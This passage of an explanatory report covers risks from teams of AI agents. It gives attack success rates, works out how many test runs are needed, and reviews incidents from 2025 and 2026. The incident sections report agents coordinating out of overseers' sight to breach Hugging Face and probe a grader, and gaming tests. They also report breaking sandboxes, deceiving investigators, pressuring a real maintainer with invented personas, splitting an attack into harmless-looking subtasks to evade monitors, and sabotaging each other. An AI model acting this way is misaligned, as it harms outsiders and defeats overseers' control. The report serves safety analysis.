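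| Request that falsely claims authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Instruction hidden in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent that gives false or useless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Two agents that collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The rows use different definitions of success, so they don't show that collusion is the least dangerous attack. A single bad agent succeeded if it misled the others or made the task fail, but collusion counted as a success only if both agents carried out their part. With GPT-4o in a fixed order, both did so in 6 percent of cases, and at least one did in 48 percent.

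The colluding agents rarely refused. They mostly went along with the plan but failed to complete it, so more capable agents might succeed more often. Limited ability was also a problem on the harmless tasks, where GPT-4o's teams used 79 percent of the required tools correctly under an orchestrator, but only 49 percent when they worked in a fixed order.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a bad agent that relied on persuasion alone, and it failed with every model and arrangement. This seems to conflict with the experiments on debate, in which one persuasive agent often changed the group's answer. This may be because a debater only has to change an opinion, while an agent in TAMAS has to get the other agents to do something harmful.

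The main results don't include a test of an agent working alone, so the high success rates in the first two rows may come from the individual agents rather than from their working as a team. They also don't separate the results by which agent was bad, so a company can't use them to tell which member to worry about, although Kavathekar and colleagues warn that an orchestrator is a single point of failure.

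### Attackers that adapt

The attacks in TAMAS and the errors that software inserts into messages are fixed in advance. Both are easy to repeat, so a company can use them to check whether an update has made its system worse. But a team of agents that passes may resist only those exact texts, as the adapted attacks by Liang and colleagues showed.

A test against an adaptive attacker needs people or programs that can see the results and revise their attacks. The company should report how often the attacks succeed within a given number of attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in late 2026, reports this rate for single models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, within 15 attacks, prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL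 94.3 percent of the time.

Attempts by one adaptive attacker aren't independent, because each builds on the last. If ten testers each spend a day attacking the department and all fail, the company has ten independent results, however many messages the testers sent. With 95 percent confidence, it can conclude only that such a tester succeeds less than about 26 percent of the time.

### How many runs are enough

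That figure comes from the same calculation as for fixed tests. If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with n clean runs, at 95 percent confidence, is the p for which this equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
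| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A department that pays no fraudster in 25 runs could therefore still pay one about every ninth time. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1 percent, it needs 299 clean runs, or 473 runs in total if one fails. TAMAS has 50 cases for each combination of attack, model and arrangement, so even where it reports a rate of zero, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent.

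Small tests can reveal large differences between models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. Even 25 runs per model would be enough to show that Astra did better, but not that it almost never oversteps.

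The runs also have to differ from one another. If the company tests 30 offers ten times each, and results for the same offer have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth only about 55 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). If none of them failed, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5 percent.

Testing five positions against three threat models at 299 runs each takes 4,485 runs, before any comparisons. Comparisons can need more runs per condition. For example, if a team fails 6 percent of the time and a single agent fails 2 percent of the time, the company needs about 370 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Because this is so many runs, the company may start by testing the members that can do irreversible harm alone, such as the coordinator and the payer.

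All these rates are for systems that already have a bad member. To estimate the overall risk, the company has to multiply them by the chance that a member goes bad, which the test doesn't measure.

### What developers publish

The developer of a company's model may have done little of this testing. Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, which accompany new models, and in August 2026 Anderson found very little in them about groups of agents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. He named Vending Bench Arena, the simulated business competition, as the only other multi-agent evaluation in system cards.

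That count leaves out at least one test of performance. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a multi-agent version scored 86.6 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, compared with 83.7 percent for the best single agent. BrowseComp measures how well sound agents work together, and Vending Bench Arena measures how rivals compete, so neither shows what happens when one member of a cooperative team goes bad.

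The cards issued since then also focus on single models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers topics including weapons knowledge, hacking, harmful requests and prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on prompt injection, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. A brief search of the cards published from September to November found no test of a team with a bad member. It may have missed one, because these documents can be very long. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages.

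Developers are promoting much larger teams. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write an operating system. Anthropic also tested the underlying model, Mythos 5.2, in over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. This test can't show whether one subagent that breaks out would lead others to follow.

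### After a passed test

A department that passes 299 runs may still fail on a rare kind of request. If a failure needs a trigger that occurs in one request in a thousand, the trigger has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in those runs. Testers can deliberately include likely triggers, such as urgent deadlines, but not ones they haven't thought of.

The result also applies only to the members that took part. Adding an eighth agent creates up to seven new connections, any of which could carry a bad message around an existing safeguard, so the company has to repeat at least the tests that involve those connections. When an orchestrator starts subagents as it works, the final team doesn't exist during the test, so testers have to limit what any new agent may do and test whether those limits hold.

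A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Suspicion doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, and thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes evidence in both directions for that model.

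Teams may be more exposed to this problem because one agent that suspects a test can tell the others. The purchasing department could reduce the risk by testing with real past requests instead of invented ones, and by checking whether its agents behave the same way in the logs of ordinary work. But those logs may contain no hijacked agents. For cases with a hijacked agent, which matter most, the company may have only evidence from agents that suspected a test.

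## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Real incidents can show how groups of agents behave when nobody has planned the failure. They are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody controlled the conditions, and the two best-documented cases began during tests of hacking ability. A company can still ask whether one bad agent caused each incident, whether the behaviour spread, and whether the agents shared a flaw or a situation that made them all misbehave.

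### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered how to communicate through a service that supplied software to all of them. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

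Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve, because the flaw they were supposed to use did not allow a break-in. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents had soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They did not submit these answers because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the grader worked. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

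No single agent seems to have been necessary for this to happen. The agent that opened the main board did not know that others had opened a different one five hours earlier. Agents had been building such boards since May. OpenAI wiped the existing board on 6 July when it replaced the shared service, and agents had a new one two days later. One coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, but it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face.

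Removing any one agent would probably have delayed the attack rather than prevented it. If any agent was indispensable, it was probably the one that found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and found the first way in the next morning. But in May, agents on an unrelated task had also found credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public.

The attack shrank when its main coordinators stopped running. By early on 12 July, all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as most important had stopped. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, so the decline doesn't show how much the attack depended on its coordinators.

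### Whether the behaviour spread or was already there

Agents spread methods by posting credentials and working techniques, which others then used. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some experiments, an agent had to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. However, Anderson cites tests by Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as independent agents that used the same amount of text.

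It is less clear whether the willingness to attack also spread. One explanation is that agents joined because their peers had. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20 percent were taking part before one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and more than 90 percent joined afterwards. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the factors that drew its models away from their goal.

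The best evidence for this explanation is that some agents risked their own tasks for others, which a wish to cheat on their own tests doesn't explain. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chances, and then hesitated. After another agent pressed it to keep its word, it appears to have gone ahead. It had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective."

The other explanation is that agents already inclined to cheat found one another. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, only 6 percent used the board, and most of those came across it while looking for a way around the test. The 90 percent figure therefore describes an unusual group. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to end up on the board the longer they were allowed to work.

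The agents also had a lot in common. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model can come up with the same idea without any contact, and METR found signs of this on the board. For example, two agents invented personal mailboxes, apparently without either having seen the other's.

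The agents' stated reasons fit this explanation somewhat better. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and an agent may not mention everything that influenced it.

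The jump from 20 to 90 percent fits both explanations, because agents learned from the message that set it off both that others were attacking Hugging Face and that the attack worked. An agent that wanted information about the grader had a reason to join once it knew the attack worked, even if it didn't care what the others were doing. One agent gave both kinds of reason: "task impossible, peers doing it."

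Researchers could separate the two by giving fresh copies of the model an unsolvable task in a sealed environment and varying what each copy reads:

| What the agent reads | Expected if agents were already inclined to attack | Expected if peers' example drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | Many look for a way in | Few do |
| A neutral note that a way in exists | Most use it | Few use it |
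| The same note, with messages from peers who have joined | Little further change | A sharp rise |
| The same note, with messages from peers who refuse | Little change | A fall |

Repeating the test with solvable tasks would show how much of the inclination comes from being stuck. METR could not run any such test on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to examine whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR's August inquiry did not cover that question.

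Both explanations may be right. If training gave every copy the same readiness to help other agents, that readiness is a common cause, and it makes messages spread more easily.

Peers sometimes held an agent back. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A company can at least fix the second problem by giving its agents a way to report other agents to a human.

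### Safeguards that were off and warnings that were missed

OpenAI had weakened the protection around these agents to measure their full ability. It ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect. According to OpenAI, general security monitoring was still running and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Anderson goes further than this account, writing that OpenAI had disabled monitoring.

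After the first alert, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The second alert came after the agents' traffic had knocked out the service. OpenAI paused its hacking tests, repaired the weakness it had found and resumed on 7 July. Incident response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

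The human check in the argument about one bad agent therefore existed here but failed, mostly because people mistook a group of agents working together for a technical fault. Preliminary experiments after the incident suggested that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. So the breach shows what such a group can do with reduced safeguards, but it is little evidence of how often this would happen with the usual ones in place.

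The keys and code that the agents had left in the shared service were still there after the agents were cut off. On 19 July, other agents, which ran on a different internal model and had not taken part in the attack, found the keys and code and used them to regain administrator access.

The investigation also had the problem of shared blind spots. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. One agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine maintenance. The copy of Sol that wrote up the incident did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second copy suggested that the first might have made the incident sound too serious. METR caught this example but says it cannot rule out that Sol misled it elsewhere. Agents had also faked entries in about 7 percent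 of the transcripts, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests.

### Agents that left accounts for later agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case in its own work. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

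Most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent was working alone on a task and its targets were outsiders, whereas the purchasing department's checker was part of a team that relied on it.

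Some of the behaviour passed from one run to another. The agents were supposed to work independently, but one publicly posted offers to cooperate with others on the same exercise and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that one agent had published its login details so that others could find them.

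The runs also show signs of a common cause. Both actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. Those nine were 21 percent of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. According to iTnews, agents in four Mythos 5 runs took the same kind of technical step without any contact. But the nine runs aren't independent evidence of the model's character, because some of those agents used what an earlier one had left them. To separate the two influences, AISI would have to repeat the exercise and delete everything each agent leaves behind before the next one starts.

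Difficult tasks played a part, as they did at OpenAI. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It doesn't yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

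AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. It had no system that watched the agents as they worked, so its security team discovered the incident through general monitoring, which showed unusual traffic. Ordinary caution by people outside the test prevented the worst outcomes. Besides the maintainer who refused the code, a member of the public became suspicious of a file and opened it only in a sealed environment. These people did not share the agents' model, goal or information, and such differences make a checker useful. AISI nevertheless says that worse outcomes were only narrowly avoided in several cases.

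### Harmful work split into harmless parts

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for a spying campaign. As Anderson describes it, the group had Claude divide the work into subtasks that looked harmless, then had other copies of Claude carry them out. Claude would probably have refused the whole job, but each copy saw only a part that gave it no reason to object. Anthropic's monitoring also failed to detect that the subtasks were parts of an attack.

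The subagents worked on the subtasks they received, and the harm came from how somebody had combined those subtasks. No subagent had to persuade or infect another. A search for a bad subagent would have found none, and replacing them all would not have prevented the harm.

The same thing could happen to the purchasing department if someone hijacked its coordinator. To leak Birch's prices to Alder, the coordinator might ask the reader for a table of all offers, the checker for the name of Alder's sales manager, and an assessor for a short note on current market prices. The department makes all of these requests every week. The coordinator would then send the note itself.

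A monitor that judges each request separately has very little evidence to use. Suppose one project in 10,000 is malicious, and each subtask the monitor sees is only twice as likely to appear in a malicious project as in an honest one. After one such subtask, the chance that the project is malicious is about 1 in 5,000. After ten, if they are independent pieces of evidence, the odds have risen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance is about 9 percent. That is high enough to justify having a person look more closely, although no single request was suspicious.

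To do this, the monitor needs a way to link the ten subtasks. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow each agent separately fail against split tasks, and says that, to his knowledge, all current monitors follow agents separately. A company that runs its own agents can label every subtask with the request that started it. This is harder for a model provider, because an attacker can spread the subtasks over several accounts. The provider could instead block entire subjects, as Anthropic does with its strictest classifiers in the most dangerous fields, but this also turns away honest users and leaves other fields unprotected. If attackers run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no provider is monitoring them, and the only barrier is the model's own refusals.

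### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic has also tested what happens when sound agents have conflicting goals. In an experiment that Anderson describes, agents shared one codebase, and each had instructions to convert it to a different programming language. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with malware that copied itself.

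This was a deliberate experiment, and Anderson says agents often took extreme action but gives no rates. It is useful here because nobody had made any of the agents bad. Each pursued the goal its operator had given it, and would presumably have converted the code without trouble on its own. Testing each agent alone would have missed the problem, which in Yang and colleagues' terms exists only in groups.

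A purchasing department could create a milder version by accident. If one manager tells an assessor agent to keep costs as low as possible and another tells a second assessor agent to buy only from local firms, the two may undo each other's entries in the supplier file. The remedy is to decide which goal takes priority before the agents start, and to prevent either agent from overwriting the other's work. Better models might make things worse if they pursued their instructions more persistently.

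The case also complicates the lesson from Hugging Face. Agents that hold to their own goals may be harder to recruit into a bad plan but quicker to fight one another. Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena suggested the same trade-off, which Anderson regards as unsolved.

### No clean case of one traitor

In a clear case of one bad agent ruining a sound team, the team would work well until one member changed, that change would cause the team to collapse, and the other members would have kept working properly without it. None of these four cases meets all these conditions.

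| Case | Role of a single agent | Spread between agents | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Several agents led, and others would probably have taken their place | Methods and assignments spread; how far willingness did is unknown | Mostly one model, with unsolvable tasks |
| AISI exercise | One agent was behind most of the unsanctioned actions, but no team depended on it | Later agents reused accounts and instructions | Mythos 5 in nine of the ten runs |
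| GTG-1002 | People directed the work through Claude | None needed | Every subagent ran on Claude and saw only its own part |
| Conflicting goals | None was bad | Hostility fed on itself | Operators gave incompatible instructions |

In one respect, GTG-1002 comes closest to a case of one bad agent bringing down a system, because controlling how the work was divided was enough to misuse every subagent. That supports the concern about orchestrators, but not the idea that an ordinary member can bring down the rest, since the harm came from the people who organised the work and not from a subagent that went bad.

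The Hugging Face case also differs from the StarCraft experiments, in which the Stalker made its team lose at the task the designers had set. OpenAI's agents formed a team that nobody had set up, and it was a problem for outsiders because it worked. A company that measured only whether its agents cooperated smoothly might have counted this as a success.

These cases are a poor sample of what goes wrong in ordinary companies. They come from two AI developers and a government institute, which run unusually capable models and have reasons to publish what they find. If a misconfigured payer ruined a real purchasing department, the company would probably fix the problem quietly, and might never learn whether the cause was the payer, a message it had read or a model that all seven agents shared. The lack of a clear case among the published incidents is therefore only weak evidence that such failures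 are rare.

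## From one team to markets and institutions

When a payment goes wrong inside the purchasing department, the company can read every agent's logs, stop the payer and repair the supplier file. It can't do any of that to Alder's sales agent, the haulier's booking agent or the bank's fraud checker. Each company sees only its own part of the network, so nobody can draw the whole message graph and search it for the member on which everything depends.

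In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe what a company loses when its agents deal with another company's agents. Its logs cover only its own systems, and they can't be joined with the other company's logs unless both identify agents in the same way. It can test its agents against imitations of the other company's agents, but usually not the real ones. It also can't undo an action on its own. In one hypothetical example, a buyer mistakenly lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. Inside a single company, a manager could cancel the order the same afternoon, but this buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

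Members of such a network also have opposed interests, so harm can occur even when every agent does what its owner wants. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software, which found that margins rose by roughly 36 percent in places with two or three competitors. The programs weren't language models and couldn't exchange messages, but each could see the others' prices. The sellers gained from the higher margins, so the companies best placed to notice had little reason to report it.

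Prices can also make a market unstable. Suppose thousands of households have agents that look for the cheapest electricity. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it at once. The supplier can't meet the demand and raises its price, so they all move to the next one. Agents queuing for a limited service can cause a similar problem. Together they can use up a daily allowance by noon, even if none of them takes more than its own task needs. A filter that inspects messages between agents would catch neither problem, because the agents don't send each other any.

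### Lessons from banks

Economists have studied such effects most closely in banks. Banks lend to one another, so when one fails, others are left with unpaid loans. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that dense links between banks absorb small losses but transmit large ones.

Suppose each of ten banks can absorb a loss of €10 million. One bank fails, and its creditors share the loss equally. Any creditor that loses more than €10 million also fails and passes the excess on to its own creditors. The table shows how many of the other nine banks fail.

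| Who lends to whom | First bank passes on €45 million | First bank passes on €180 million |
|---|---|---|
| A ring, in which each bank has one creditor | 4 | 9 |
| All ten lend to one another | 0 | 9 |
| Two separate groups of five, with all linked inside each group | 4 | 4 |

When all ten banks lend to one another, nine creditors share the €45 million loss and lose €5 million each, which they can afford. In the ring, one creditor takes the whole loss, fails and passes on the remaining €35 million. A loss of €180 million is twice what the nine banks can absorb together, so when all ten are linked, it spreads to the other nine and they all fail. Some banks survive a loss that large only when the ten are split into two separate groups, because the loss stays within one group. The example leaves out a limit in the real model, in which a bank can't pass on more than it owes and depositors or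 other outside creditors bear the rest.

The comparison with agents works for workload and money, but not for information. If one of ten checkers fails, the other nine can each take a ninth of its requests, but if it sends them a false claim about a supplier, each of them receives the whole claim.

*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) warned that banks can each become more diversified while the system becomes less diverse. Suppose there are two kinds of loan. In a given year, each kind has a 9 percent chance of losing 40 percent of its value and a 1 percent chance of losing everything, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses at least 30 percent of its money.

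If two banks each hold a different kind of loan, each fails 10 percent of the time and both fail together 1 percent of the time. If both banks instead hold half of each kind, a 40 percent fall in the value of one kind means each bank loses only 20 percent, and both survive. Each bank now fails only 2.8 percent of the time, but they always fail together, so the risk that both fail has almost tripled.

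The same could happen if every company replaced the AI model it had chosen with an identical mix of three models. A regulator that inspected companies one at a time would see only the improvement in each company.

### A simulated market of language-model traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines whether individually better models could make a market less stable. It splits each trader's action into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value by pushing the price back towards that value. The remainder is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. Independent remainders cancel out as more traders join, but correlated ones don't, for the same reason that the effective number of members has a ceiling.

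Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven models 64 trading situations and removing the corrective part from their answers. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging a large crowd of such models would therefore reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

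This is the main evidence that better models behave more alike, but it has weaknesses. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are far from 21 independent observations. The remainder also includes sensible reactions, such as those to analysts' views, and weaker models may simply react more erratically, which would lower their correlation without making them safer.

The simulated market had one asset and ran for 100 rounds. The true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders placed random orders. The others all ran on the same language model and saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. The price then moved according to the difference between buy and sell orders.

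When the estimates were the only guidance, the price stayed closer to the true value as the language models' share of the traders grew. With no random traders left, the price was off by 1.33 on average with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it reacted most cautiously to a wrong price, so errors lasted longer.

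In another experiment, every trader also read eight comments on the market in each round. Generic comments with mixed messages did little damage. But when all eight claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told traders to use a lower figure, the models made the market much worse. When all the traders were models, the average price error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent with generic comments to 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

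A company has good reason to choose the best model it can get. But if its competitors choose the same model and their agents all read the same news, the agents may all wrongly sell at once, leaving nobody to buy. Agents that used to correct prices would then push them further from the true value.

The experiment supports the second half of this argument better than the first. Sonnet did worst with the misleading comments, but three models with three runs per condition are too few to establish that better models are easier to mislead. Each market also contained only one language model, so the runs don't show how a mix of capable models would behave. And because the comments told traders what to do, some of the damage may have come from traders obeying them rather than reasoning alike.

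### The risk that numbers don't dilute

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyze shared models mathematically. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. Its parameters are illustrative and don't come from any real market, so the results show how risks could combine but not how large they are.

Their measure is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent of years. Suppose a shared model has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that costs every company using it €1 million. The expected loss is €10,000 per company. In the worst 5 percent of years, the average loss per company is €200,000 (€1 million × 0.01/0.05), whether a hundred companies use the model or a million. If each company had an independent 1 percent risk, the average loss across a very large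 group would be close to €10,000 per company every year. An insurer could cover that easily.

Using different models would reduce this risk, but not another that Nagaraj and Lee describe, which is that agents may defer to one another more in a crisis. If each agent's harm increases by a share λ of the average harm its peers do, the group's total harm is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be without this influence. If λ is 0.2 on an ordinary day, the total is 1.25 times as large. If λ rises to 0.8 in a crisis, the total is five times as large, even if no two agents run on the same model. Dividing the agents into groups that don't respond to each other would help, unless a crisis strikes all the groups at once.

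Dividing a network into isolated groups also limits how far a message spreads. A message that would reach 31 percent of a large network reaches only about 3 percent if the network is divided into ten isolated groups and the message starts in one of them. An attacker who plants the message in all ten groups can still reach 31 percent.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only removing the dangerous ability or the shared dependence can reduce the harm from irreversible actions that a shared fault sets off, and that monitoring, redundancy and rollback can't. This follows partly from their assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action. In practice, a company can sometimes choose when an action becomes irreversible. If the bank holds large payments for a day, people have a day to notice a problem.

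### Why institutions may cope

People share software, training and habits too. Trading programs that used no language model contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off American share prices. Agents should therefore be compared with the people and programs they replace. Ross and colleagues instead compared their models with traders who placed orders at random and so couldn't be misled by news. Human traders might also have sold after reading eight unanimous comments.

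Institutions already have ways of containing bad members. Contracts make suppliers liable for goods they don't deliver. Exchanges require deposits to cover traders' losses, auditors look for payments that nobody approved, and a period for objections gives people time to stop a bad deal before it takes effect. Reid and colleagues think many such controls carry over to AI agents, including narrow permissions and the rule that whoever requests a payment may not approve it. They compare interactions between agents from different companies to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because the two countries' regulators and air traffic control systems follow common rules.

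Many failures also stay local. If the purchasing department wrongly chooses Alder, Birch loses an order and one office gets worse chairs. A hospital that buys blood bags won't be affected unless it relies on the same model, bank or haulier.

Some of these protections work less well on agents. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter a program, and thousands of copies can repeat a mistake before an auditor sees it. The law can still hold the owners responsible, but somebody has to work out whose agent did what, or whether an agent was involved.

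### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 showed how hard that can be. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services broke down worldwide. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country. Within a week, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages, and many people suspected a cyberattack or AI agents.

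Investigators found ordinary technical causes, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Microsoft's preliminary findings were that a software defect had been in its networking servers since July. On the day of the outage, about 14 percent of capacity was already unavailable for another reason, and a routine change sent extra traffic through the defective servers. As some of them stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to the rest, until more than 80 percent were down. The outage happened without AI or a bad message, but the same kind of overload could bring down a group of checkers after one of them stops.

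Old telecommunications equipment at the FAA became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites involved. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day. The head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", although his staff had not yet found the root cause. According to Profile.ru's *"Цифровой шторм" в США*, a Russian chronology of the outages, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and the NSA blamed routine maintenance.

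AI may still have contributed indirectly. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that AI now finds weaknesses in enormous numbers of systems, which pressures companies and agencies to repair them all at once. Each repair can break something else. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, attributes a similar view to security specialists. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, expects this to cause more outages for months, according to Profile.ru. Hurried repairs would then be a common cause of the outages, but no organisation would find a misbehaving agent in its logs. The explanation fits some cases less well than others, since Microsoft's defect was four months old.

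One company founder told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suggested the cause was something the systems shared, possibly AI. Whether he is right depends on how often such failures happen anyway. If large organisations normally have two noticeable outages a week between them, chance alone will produce a week with six or more about every 14 months. If they normally have one every two weeks, such a week will happen by chance about once in 1,350 years. People also paid more attention after the first two failures, so they may have counted outages they would otherwise have ignored.

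To test the explanation based on hurried repairs, investigators would need to know which changes each organisation made, why it made them, and how often similar changes had failed before. That information is spread across companies and agencies that have reasons not to share it. The outages show that a small technical fault, whatever its cause, can stop essential services across a country for a day, but so far they aren't evidence that AI agents can bring down institutions.

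### What the remedies would require

Researchers have proposed several remedies for failures that cross company boundaries. They differ mainly in who would have to cooperate.

| Remedy | What it could limit | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on concentration | A flaw in one model that hits a whole industry | A regulator that knows which models companies use | Different models can still fail together |
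| Incident reporting | Repetition of the same failure elsewhere | A common format and legal protection for those who report | It starts after the harm, and some failures benefit the company that should report them |
| Agent identity | Damage that nobody can trace to an owner | An issuer that everyone trusts, and a quick way to cancel an identity | A hijacked agent keeps its genuine identity |
| Trading halts | Cascades that move faster than people | Someone with the authority to stop several platforms | Sound orders stop too |
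| Delays before a deal is final | Mistakes that a company can't reverse alone | Agreement between the trading partners | Every deal takes longer |
| Signed logs and joint tests | Failures that no company can explain alone | Partners that share records and test their agents together | Outsiders don't take part |

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues includes delays, signed logs and joint tests among its controls, which it sorts by who can put them in place. The company and Alder could agree to all three by contract, without waiting for a new law. For example, both could confirm the price and quantity in a fixed format, then wait a day before the order became binding. This would have given the buyer in the server example a chance to catch the mistake, but it would not help with an agent that the company meets only once on the open web.

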